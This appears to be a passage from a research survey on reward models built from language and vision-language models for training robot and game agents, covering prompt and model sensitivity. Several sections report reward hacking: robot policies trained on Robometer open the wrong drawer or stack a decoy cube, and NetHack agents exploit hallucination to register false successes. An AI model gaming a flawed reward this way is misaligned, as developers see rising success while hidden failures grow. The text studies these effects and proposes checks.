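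In tests on 25 incidents, abstaining reduced the hallucination rate from 6% to 2%. The system requested outside feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. This overhead is reasonable if the feedback comes from a quick simulation, but high if a security expert has to provide it.

An agent that also has an environment reward can more easily do without the model's feedback. When Lin and colleagues' scorer receives contradictory rankings, the agent gets no extra reward and no person has to step in. The agent then learns more slowly, and this can happen where it most needs help, because the states where the model's rankings contradict each other may also be those where the agent is stuck.

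## What robots learn when trained on visual reward models

Many of the errors in the experiments described so far were artificial or came from older similarity models. *CriticHack* studies the errors that occur naturally in Robometer and RoboReward. The researchers trained robot policies against frozen copies of both models, then used the simulator's record of joints and contacts to determine what the robot had done. The reward models received only camera images, so their mistakes could not affect this measurement.

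### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the drawer above is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on another object and does not complete the requested task. Here, that means pulling the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and leaving the middle drawer less than 54 mm open. In most of the other failures, the robot makes little progress on anything.

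The robot used a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements through repeated small corrections. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. It was then trained with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the end of each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight images, and this estimate was the reward. For comparison, the policy was also trained with a true completion reward, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened. Every trained policy was tested on the same 512 random seeds.

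| Reward during training | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both numbers rose in every Robometer run. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 points more with Robometer than with a reward for true completion (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The starting policy, task and training algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

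In the method published by Liang and colleagues, the reward at each step is Robometer's progress estimate minus a fixed penalty, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of the real successes did. On Liang and colleagues' bowl task, Robometer's success signals were all correct. The drawer instruction may be harder because it distinguishes the drawers only by position, and vision-language models have known weaknesses with spatial relations.

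The rise in success also hides some of the damage. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of the additional successes the robot also pulled out the upper drawer. With true completion as the reward, success rose by 14.5 points, and the robot also pulled out the upper drawer in about a quarter of the additional successes.

A second experiment, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, shows where the new failures came from by comparing attempts from the same seeds before and after Robometer training. Of the attempts that had originally failed without choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The policy had mostly replaced unproductive movements with opening a drawer, but it learned little from the reward about which drawer to open.

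The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka robot arm, with a cabinet built to the simulator's dimensions and no further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials, compared with 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after training on true completion, though the trials were too few to establish these gains. A developer who recorded only successes would have seen an apparent improvement from Robometer training and missed that wrong-drawer failures had nearly tripled.

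### Why two usual checks pass

Before training, developers commonly check that a reward model scores successes above failures. During training, they check that the success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

A standard measure for the first check is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 comparing successes with all failures, but only 0.539 comparing successes with wrong-object failures.

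Other failures account for the good overall figure. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Against the other failures alone, AUROC was 0.914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Fluri and colleagues showed in theory that a good average can hide harmful errors in rare situations, and the wrong-drawer failure is a practical example.

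To test whether Robometer used the word "middle" at all, the researchers gave it the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so the kind of task did affect the score. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward made the same mistake. Subtracting each attempt's score under the wrong-drawer instruction from its score under the correct one made the ranking worse, and successes then ranked above wrong-object failures in only 19% of pairs.

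These results also qualify the 0.83 correlation that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and a policy's final success rate. A more accurate reward model may well produce more successes, but a success rate doesn't show which failures became more common.

### The reweighting rule

Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures, so it may seem odd that training increased both. A simplified model of training explains why. Let qᵢ be the starting probability of outcome i, pᵢ its probability after training, and rᵢ its reward. Suppose training chooses the new probabilities that maximise

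Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the policy has not changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another cannot increase the total. Adding a little probability to outcome i changes the total at the rate

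rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β

This rate must therefore be the same for every outcome. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of qᵢ · exp(rᵢ/β) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the rule is to multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total.

This example uses the drawer task with β = 1. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes every attempt receives the mean score for its outcome.

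| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score) | Share × exp(score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 32.6 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 26.0 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 82.2 | 58.4% |
| Total | 100% | | | 140.8 | 100% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common because both score well above the average of 0.32, while other failures become less common. When β is large and the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the average for all attempts, regardless of whether it scores higher or lower than success.

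Lowering β lets the policy move further from its starting point, which raises its average score. An outcome keeps becoming more common only while its own score is above that rising average. With the fixed scores in the example, wrong-object failures would reach about 37% of attempts before declining. Stopping training early would therefore limit the problem but not remove it.

Real scores also vary among attempts with the same outcome, and the highest-scoring attempts matter most under strong optimisation. If most of those are wrong-object failures, training can make such failures more common and successes less common. This happened in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would at least notice the drop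 in the success rate.

The restricted version is close to the situation the formula describes. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The formula fits full training less closely. The researchers applied the rule to the individual scores and chose β to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. The rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. One reason for the gap is that training can create new behaviour, whereas reweighting only changes how common existing behaviour is.

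### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

For a second task, the researchers made their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy was usually the alternative to stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, and the average score over all attempts did not matter.

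When the decoy was also nearly red, Robometer's scores depended more on position than on which cube the robot had stacked. The target scored 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second. The decoy scored 0.52 and 0.67. This led to opposite predictions for two placements:

- With the target in the first position, stacking the decoy would score 0.67 and stacking the target 0.55, so wrong-object failures should rise.
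- With the cubes swapped, stacking the target would score 0.73 and stacking the decoy 0.52, so wrong-object failures should not rise.

In a third setting, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave very low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy had the same position preference for both decoy colours, and the scores favoured the target's position overall, so the researchers again predicted no rise.

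All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training with Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69%, while training with a reward for true success eliminated them. In the other two settings, training with Robometer reduced these failures from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%. These results support the rule more strongly than the drawer results do, because swapping two cubes reversed the effect of the same reward model on the same policy.

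A developer who had tested only the second placement would have found a high success rate and no wrong-object failures, and could have missed that Robometer was mostly rewarding the cube's position.

### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so *CriticHack* turns it into a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test seeds.
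2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect more wrong-object failures after training.

In the drawer task, the comparison is with the average over all attempts, because wrong-object failures could replace any other attempt. In the stacking task, the comparison is with correct stacks. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run took 5,040. Without a simulator to label the attempts, a person can label them by watching the videos.

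The check gave the right answer in all nine studies with full training, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction beforehand. It would also have worked on the real robot. In videos of the starting policy, wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

However, the gap between the scores is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Wrong-object failures scored 0.70 against an average of 0.63 with Robometer's published recipe, and 0.61 against 0.32 with its success probability. Although the first gap is much smaller, each reward produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than rewarding true completion did. Developers also have to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure, so the check would miss a mistake that first appears during training.

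### Putting the other objects back

The researchers also repaired the reward without labelling any attempts. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator state behind each of the eight images, but returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position. It then renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, that drawer now appears closed, and Robometer detects no progress.

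On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the most trouble, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object failures disappeared. On the real robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

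Two control experiments support the explanation. Rendering the images again without moving any objects back did not solve the problem, so the second rendering alone can't account for the improvement. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the policy worse, and the robot then succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts. The robot nearly always nudged another drawer even when it succeeded, so the rule withheld the reward for 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

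The repair needs a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can restore its state. A developer with that much access could often program a direct test of success instead, and on the drawer task the repaired reward was no better than one based on true completion. The repair would mainly be useful in simulators with many tasks, where writing a separate test for each one takes too long.

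Another option is to train a small classifier to recognise success. On the second drawer layout, training only on the output of a classifier fitted to 384 labelled attempts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score gave nearly the same result, so the much larger reward model added no measurable benefit.

*CriticHack* covers only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and its robot trials covered only the drawer. Both tasks contain an object that is easy to confuse with the target, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Even in these experiments, training on a visual reward clearly increased wrong-object failures in only 11 of 29 settings.

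### Gains and setbacks in other robot experiments

Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence that such rewards can bring large gains without this side effect. Their training method leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate at moving the bowl rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes of robot time. Robometer classified no failed attempts as successes during that run, which is direct evidence that it was not rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object.

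With RoboReward, success on the same task rose to 55%, even though most of its success signals were false. Similarly, in the drawer results, a reward that often favoured the wrong object still increased success. On a longer task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer. The starting policy often dropped the corn beside the pot. RoboReward tended to label this a success, so the robot moved on to the lid, and the trained policy kept dropping corn in various parts of the dish rack.

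Robometer did less well in another set of experiments. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot with three rewards: a plain reward for success, Robometer's score, and the paper's own method, also called RARM. The table shows successes in 30 test attempts after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
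| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the eraser task, Robometer was ahead of the plain success reward by 13 successes to 9 after 30 training attempts, but the two were level after 90. Its feedback may have sped up early learning without improving the final result. On the hand-over task, Robometer was behind throughout, and the final gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to unreliable progress estimates.

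RARM uses a small network instead of a language model. The network compares the robot's last few frames with a video of one successful demonstration and finds the closest match. The robot gets a reward only if the match is close enough and lies further along in the demonstration than any earlier match. Like BiMI, RARM gives no reward below a threshold. In one pair of clothes-folding attempts, the failure got half as much reward as the success with RARM, but 88% as much with Robometer's estimates. Without the threshold, RARM would have given the failure almost twice as much reward as the success.

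The method needs a successful demonstration of each task. Yang and colleagues expect it to have difficulty with repetitive tasks, where the same scene appears at several stages. They report success rates but not wrong-object failures, so some of these could still be occurring despite the gains.

### Small differences in simulation

*Large Reward Models* compares several visual rewards with the simulator's own reward, using PPO and the same starting policy. The paper trains three versions of Qwen3-VL 8B. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one judges whether the task is complete, and one decides which of two images is closer to the goal.

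| Reward during training | Success on ManiSkill3 tasks |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's reward | 60.7% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Completion model | 57.0% |
| Image comparison model | 56.6% |
| All three models added together | 55.3% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

Training with the progress model produced about two-thirds of the gain from training with the simulator's reward. But each row comes from a single trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy varied by roughly one to three points, so the differences between rows are too small for a reliable ranking. Training was also short. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so any benefit from a reward model was likely to be small.

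The researchers also checked the progress model's scores against the simulator. AUROC was 0.874 on attempts by the starting policy and 0.950 on attempts by a policy trained with the model's rewards. They attribute the increase to the trained policy reaching successful states more often. The drawer results suggest caution, because AUROC across all failures can be high even when one kind of failure scores as high as success.

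The same models produced larger gains on real robots, where the researchers used the scores to select training data. The starting policy made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the progress model scored the recordings. The researchers duplicated the best recordings, cut others off shortly after their highest score, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy to imitate what remained.

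| Task | Before | After selection by Qwen3-VL | After selection by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The progress model improved the policy on all four tasks, but the original Qwen3-VL, without the additional training, made it worse on two of them. Selecting recordings once gives a policy less opportunity to exploit scoring errors than repeated training does, because the policy never has new behaviour scored. The study didn't include a comparison with recordings chosen by people, so it doesn't show how many more successes a perfect judge would have produced.

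Visual rewards can also be useful because they allow more practice. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* trained a policy inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action. A vision-language model supplied the reward, because the predicted images have no true state to check. This policy succeeded in 52.3% of tests, against 47.9% for a policy trained on true rewards from about 500 episodes in the ordinary simulator. On the longest tasks, it gained 15.6 points, while training on about 2,500 ordinary episodes gained only 2.2. These results show that an imperfect reward can beat a correct one when it comes with much more practice. They don't show that the visual reward itself was better, because the two methods also differed in their source of experience.

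## Experiments on prompt wording and choice of model

Changing the prompt, the language model or the description of the state can affect an agent during training or in operation. If a new prompt alters the feedback during training, the trained policy retains the effect. If the policy itself reads text, new wording can also change how the agent behaves after training.

### A reworded prompt in NetHack

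*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained its reward model on Llama 2 70B's preferences between 500,000 pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens." NetHack shows such messages on 10 to 20% of its screens. Motif gives no reward for messages that score in the lower half and divides the other scores by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second appearance of a message therefore gets an eighth of the reward for the first. Without this division, agents got stuck trying to use armour and weapons, which their set of actions didn't allow.

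An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and training on both worked better still. The agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon unprepared, while Motif's agent killed more monsters and lived longer. The score-trained agent killed its own pet in 99% of games, which gained it points, compared with 33% for Motif's agent.

Combining the two rewards had a strange effect on the hardest task, which pays 50 for finding a character called the oracle more than five levels down. Agents succeeded in about 30% of attempts, on a task where no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat it, which makes the player's character hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. If a nearby monster then looked like the oracle,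 the program recorded a success. (This hallucination is part of the game and has nothing to do with ungrounded output.)

Agents trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to unintended behaviour when combined. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive long enough to exploit a flaw in the game's reward. When the researchers stopped counting successes during hallucination, agents trained with both rewards still found the oracle, though less often.

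The researchers then reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. With the new wording, agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. The rewording did not significantly change the game score, perhaps because there are far more ways to raise a score than to find the oracle. Because the researchers tried only one rewording, the result shows that wording can completely change what an agent learns, but not how often this happens.

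A small change in reward can have a large effect when two strategies are almost equally good. If one is worth 0.50 and the other 0.49, adding 0.02 to the second makes it the better one, and the agent may learn entirely different behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) develops a theory of such jumps for language models trained by reinforcement learning. In its experiment, a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model learned from three reward models, and a slight change to one of them greatly changed the trained policy. A small change in the training data, with the same reward models, also had a large effect. Comparing two prompts therefore requires repeated runs, since other small differences can produce effects of similar size.

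Sensitivity to the prompt can also be useful. Klissarov and colleagues added one sentence to a basic prompt to produce agents with different aims. The agent told to prefer gold collected 106% more of it, the one told to prefer combat killed 150% more monsters, and the one told to go down the dungeon descended 17% more often. The combat prompt didn't specify what to fight, and it also raised the reward for attacking the agent's own dog, which had ranked among the worst events under the default prompt.

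### Adding a baseline prompt

With an image model, the prompt can be just a description of the goal. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with goals such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The basic reward in their method, VLM-RM, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the goal description and the current image.

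An image contains much that has nothing to do with the goal, such as the floor and the lighting. VLM-RM can reduce the influence of these details with a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal. Here it was "a humanoid robot". If b is the vector for that sentence, the direction from b to g represents the difference that kneeling makes. The method splits the distance between the image and the goal into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and shrinks the second part:

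reward = 1 − ½ [ d_along² + (1 − α)² d_off² ]

This is the ordinary cosine similarity when α = 0, and it depends only on the position along the line between the two prompts when α = 1.

In an invented example, an image of the robot kneeling in odd lighting has d_along = 0.2 and d_off = 1.0, and an image of it standing in normal lighting has d_along = 0.6 and d_off = 0.8. With α = 0, kneeling scores 0.48 and standing scores 0.50, so the agent would learn to stand. With α = 0.5, kneeling scores higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.74 for standing.

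Rocamonde and colleagues measured the quality of these rewards with the EPIC distance, which for such tasks equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and human labels of success. A perfect reward has a distance of 0, and an unrelated one has a distance of 0.71. Most values of α between 0 and 1 gave a smaller distance than either endpoint, and the baseline prompt helped small models most. One reason not to set α to 1 is that the line between the two sentences' embeddings may not capture everything relevant.

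Without the baseline prompt, the humanoid learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the authors labelled the attempts. The success rates come from the best of four training runs, as measured by CLIP's own reward, so they show what the method can achieve on a good run.

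### Changing the picture and the size of the model

The description of the state mattered as much as the prompt. With the humanoid's standard appearance and camera, the agent knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%. In MountainCar, agents failed to learn from CLIP's rewards until the researchers gave the mountain and car realistic textures. These changes made the images more like the photographs on which CLIP had trained, while the task and the robot's body stayed the same.

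*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* compared four ways of describing a grid world to Llama 3 70B. A map drawn in text characters produced more reliable hints than the other three descriptions, one of which listed objects by their position relative to the agent. The comparison measured only the quality of the hints, so the effect on trained agents is unknown.

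Rocamonde and colleagues also used four CLIP models of increasing size to train agents to kneel. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The EPIC distance, however, improved smoothly from one model to the next, so a developer who tracked only the accuracy of the reward couldn't have predicted which model would be good enough. The experiment used two runs per model on a single task, so the jump may be less sharp elsewhere.

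Larger models also gave better results in other early experiments. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) found that they gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents in two visual environments. Motif's agents did better at reaching the third dungeon level with each larger version of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), and LaGO's agents learned much less from a small model.

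By 2026, researchers had more models to choose from, and the best one could depend on the task. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two images was closer to a goal, with 100 questions per task. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Balance a pole | Open a drawer | Milk a cow in Minecraft | Hunt a cow in Minecraft |
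|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 84% | 78% | 76% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 56% | 54% | 90% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 67% | 7% | 62% | 59% |

Gemini had the best average, but the much smaller Phi-3.5 beat it on milking a cow. On the drawer-opening task, CLIP scored the wrong image higher nearly every time, so its reward favored states further from the goal. An agent trained on CLIP's scores opened the drawer in 33% of tests, while Chen and colleagues' agent, trained on preferences from a generative model, always opened it. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

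### How a model's habits enter the policy

Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested changes to both prompt wording and choice of model with MIRA, which stores a language model's suggested moves and subgoals and rewards the agent for similar behaviour. They first rewrote the prompt for FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, in simpler words, and the learning curves barely changed. However, both versions showed the model the whole map and asked for a short safe path, so the answers had little room to differ, and plain PPO solves this task anyway. The result provides little evidence about tasks where the model has to interpret a partial view.

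Changing the model had a larger effect. The researchers built MIRA's memory with each of six models, using the same procedure from the start of training, on the key-and-door task with distracting objects. Gemma 3 27B did poorly because of the needless door checks described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured cautious exploration, and its agent improved early, stalled, and eventually recovered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini led to fast early learning, and o4-mini's agent reached the highest final return. The other two models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

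In MIRA, a language model's habit affects the agent's behaviour through the advantage. When the agent's position, direction and action match a stored step, the program adds a bonus to the advantage based on the model's confidence and the estimated reward of the stored sequence. Suppose the critic gives an unnecessary door check an advantage of −0.02, and the stored sequence has a confidence of 0.9 and an estimated reward of 0.5. The full bonus is 0.45. With a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.09 and raises the advantage to +0.07. PPO then makes the door check more likely, although the critic rated it slightly harmful. Because the bonus measures resemblance to the model's plan, a useless step in a generally good plan gets as large a bonus as a useful one.

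The best plans also often left out the first steps. Claude tended to write complete routes from the starting position, while o4-mini's suggestions often began after the agent had picked up the key. Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that the missing steps made the agent explore on its own first and learn the layout of the room. Some of o4-mini's suggestions also contained detours that proved useful later. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers based them on reading the models' answers and didn't test them, for example by cutting the first half of Claude's routes.

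Changing the model late in training did much less harm. The researchers replaced o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro near the end and switched off the filter that normally rejects low-confidence advice. In one situation, the agent had already searched the room and no key was visible, which implied that it was carrying the key. Gemini's advice didn't fit, apparently because the model treated the agent as still searching. Learning slowed and the final return fell slightly, but performance didn't collapse. By then the agent had its own experience to learn from, and the model's influence on the advantage had shrunk.

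Language models also pick up habits from the judges whose scores they train on. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the judge that scored answers during reinforcement learning. A Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and the trained model hit its length limit more often. Klissarov and colleagues had noticed a similar preference for longer messages in Llama 2. On overall performance, though, a 32-billion-parameter judge in *QUBRIC* was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with Sonnet. The paper attributes this to how consistently a judge applies the given criteria, which may matter more than its general ability.

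Some methods still work when the language model is changed. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) uses a language model to adjust how an agent explores, and it improved on the standard agent with every model tested. One possible reason is that advice about exploration does not change the environment reward, so the agent can still learn that a suggestion was bad.

### Better judgments, worse agents

The format of a language-model judge's answer can matter more than its accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with another language model judging each answer against a list of criteria. They varied only the judge's instructions or the judge itself. In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10.

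With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the 0-to-10 scale agreed less often with a panel of three larger models, but training with it produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward among eight answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. A finer scale breaks many of these ties, which apparently made up for the lost accuracy. With a weaker judge, the finer scale produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

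Asking for the verdict before the explanation also helped, giving the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons. For one small model, it raised the score on science questions from 0.302 to 0.346. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then choose a verdict to fit it. Most of the other differences were smaller, and a language model graded the final answers, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison.

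### Agents that overfit to a prompt

When a language model is itself the agent, it reads a prompt at every step, including after training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) tested how much such an agent depends on the prompt's format. They trained small language models with PPO on a text version of BabyAI and on a set of household tasks. The four prompt formats contained the same information. One used line breaks, one changed the order, one used tags like those in a web page, and one used ordinary prose.

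Two of the models succeeded in over 90% of household tasks with the prompt format used in training, but with another format, success fell by more than 30% in some cases. The researchers call this prompt overfitting. The likely cause is how the models represent prompts internally. In the smallest model, the representations of two different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while those of the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38, so the model was representing the layout of the text more strongly than its content.

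Training on all four formats made success rates more even, but it lowered the peak, and the similarity between formats stayed at 0.37. Aissi and colleagues then trained the agent to act with only one format instead, and added a penalty whenever two versions of the same situation weren't clearly closer together than two different situations. This raised the similarity between formats to 0.81. The table shows success rates on household tasks with a fifth format that neither method had used.

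| Model | Trained to act with four formats | Trained to act with one format, plus the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

The remedy worked less well in BabyAI, where GPT-Neo still did badly with the prose format. These models are very small by current standards, and the researchers had to write the alternative formats in advance.

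### When more feedback makes decisions worse

Adding information to a prompt can also make it worse. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, had language models choose every move in three MiniGrid rooms, without any training. They started with a description of the task, then added kinds of feedback one at a time. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's success rate over 100 episodes.

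| Contents of the prompt | Small empty room | Large empty room | Room with a dividing wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 98% | 94% | 36% |
| + results of earlier moves | 96% | 64% | 22% |
| + reward for each move | 93% | 63% | 18% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves, for comparison | 44% | 11% | 6% |

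The last addition, the strategy summary, did the most damage. When the researchers added only this summary to the task description, Llama failed every time in all three rooms. A poor summary could mislead the model at each later step. Adding only the total reward did little harm in two of the rooms. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, had less consistent results. In the small room, it succeeded 80% of the time with the task description alone and 88% with everything included, but in the room with the wall, its success rate fell from 29% to 20%.

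PPO, trained separately on each room, succeeded every time. Both language models were small, so the result doesn't show a general limit on what language models can do with feedback. Extra information can help if the model uses it well. Adding a sentence of advice about NetHack improved Motif's agents, and giving the model in *LLM-Explorer* less information about the agent's recent actions made learning worse.

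### One-word changes to a robot's instructions

Newer robot policies built on vision-language models are still sensitive to the wording of instructions during operation. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested two of these policies, π0 and π0.5, in simulation without changing either. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of attempts when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". In one of π0's tasks, leaving out the word "purple" before "eggplant" cut success from 69% to 8%, although its training had included rephrased instructions to prevent such sensitivity.

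These are the most extreme cases from a deliberate search, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording. But large effects were common on tasks that π0.5 had trained on, where 44% of the tested pairs of phrases differed by at least 18 points, with a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. On other tasks only 5% did. Watts and Cui suggest that this is because the policy responds to wording only where it has been trained to, rather than because it is robust. Convoluted instructions reduced success from 97% to 47% on the familiar tasks and hardly changed it on the unfamiliar ones, where it was already about 50%.

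Some of the apparent failure to generalise was also due to phrasing. With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that named unfamiliar objects, but the gap fell to 3 points with the best phrase found for each task.

Watts and Cui had Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 study thousands of scored phrases and write 10 to 20 rules for wording π0's instructions, such as keeping the word "plate" instead of replacing it with "dish". A vision-language model then uses the rules to rewrite each instruction once, before the robot moves. On twelve new tasks, this raised success by 16 to 27% relative to the original wording. The improvement held across three rewriting models, and the choice of Claude model made no apparent difference to the rules. No fixed rule suits every case, since adding "purple" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

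The rewriting also makes the robot depend on another model while operating, though only for one query per instruction. If that model is unavailable, the robot can still act, but its success again depends on how the user phrases the request.

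## Removing the model from small reinforcement learning agents

Some methods use a language model only while a small agent trains and then test the agent alone. In LLM4Teach, an early example, a model with 130 billion parameters taught a policy with about 24,000 (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

### A teacher that is often wrong

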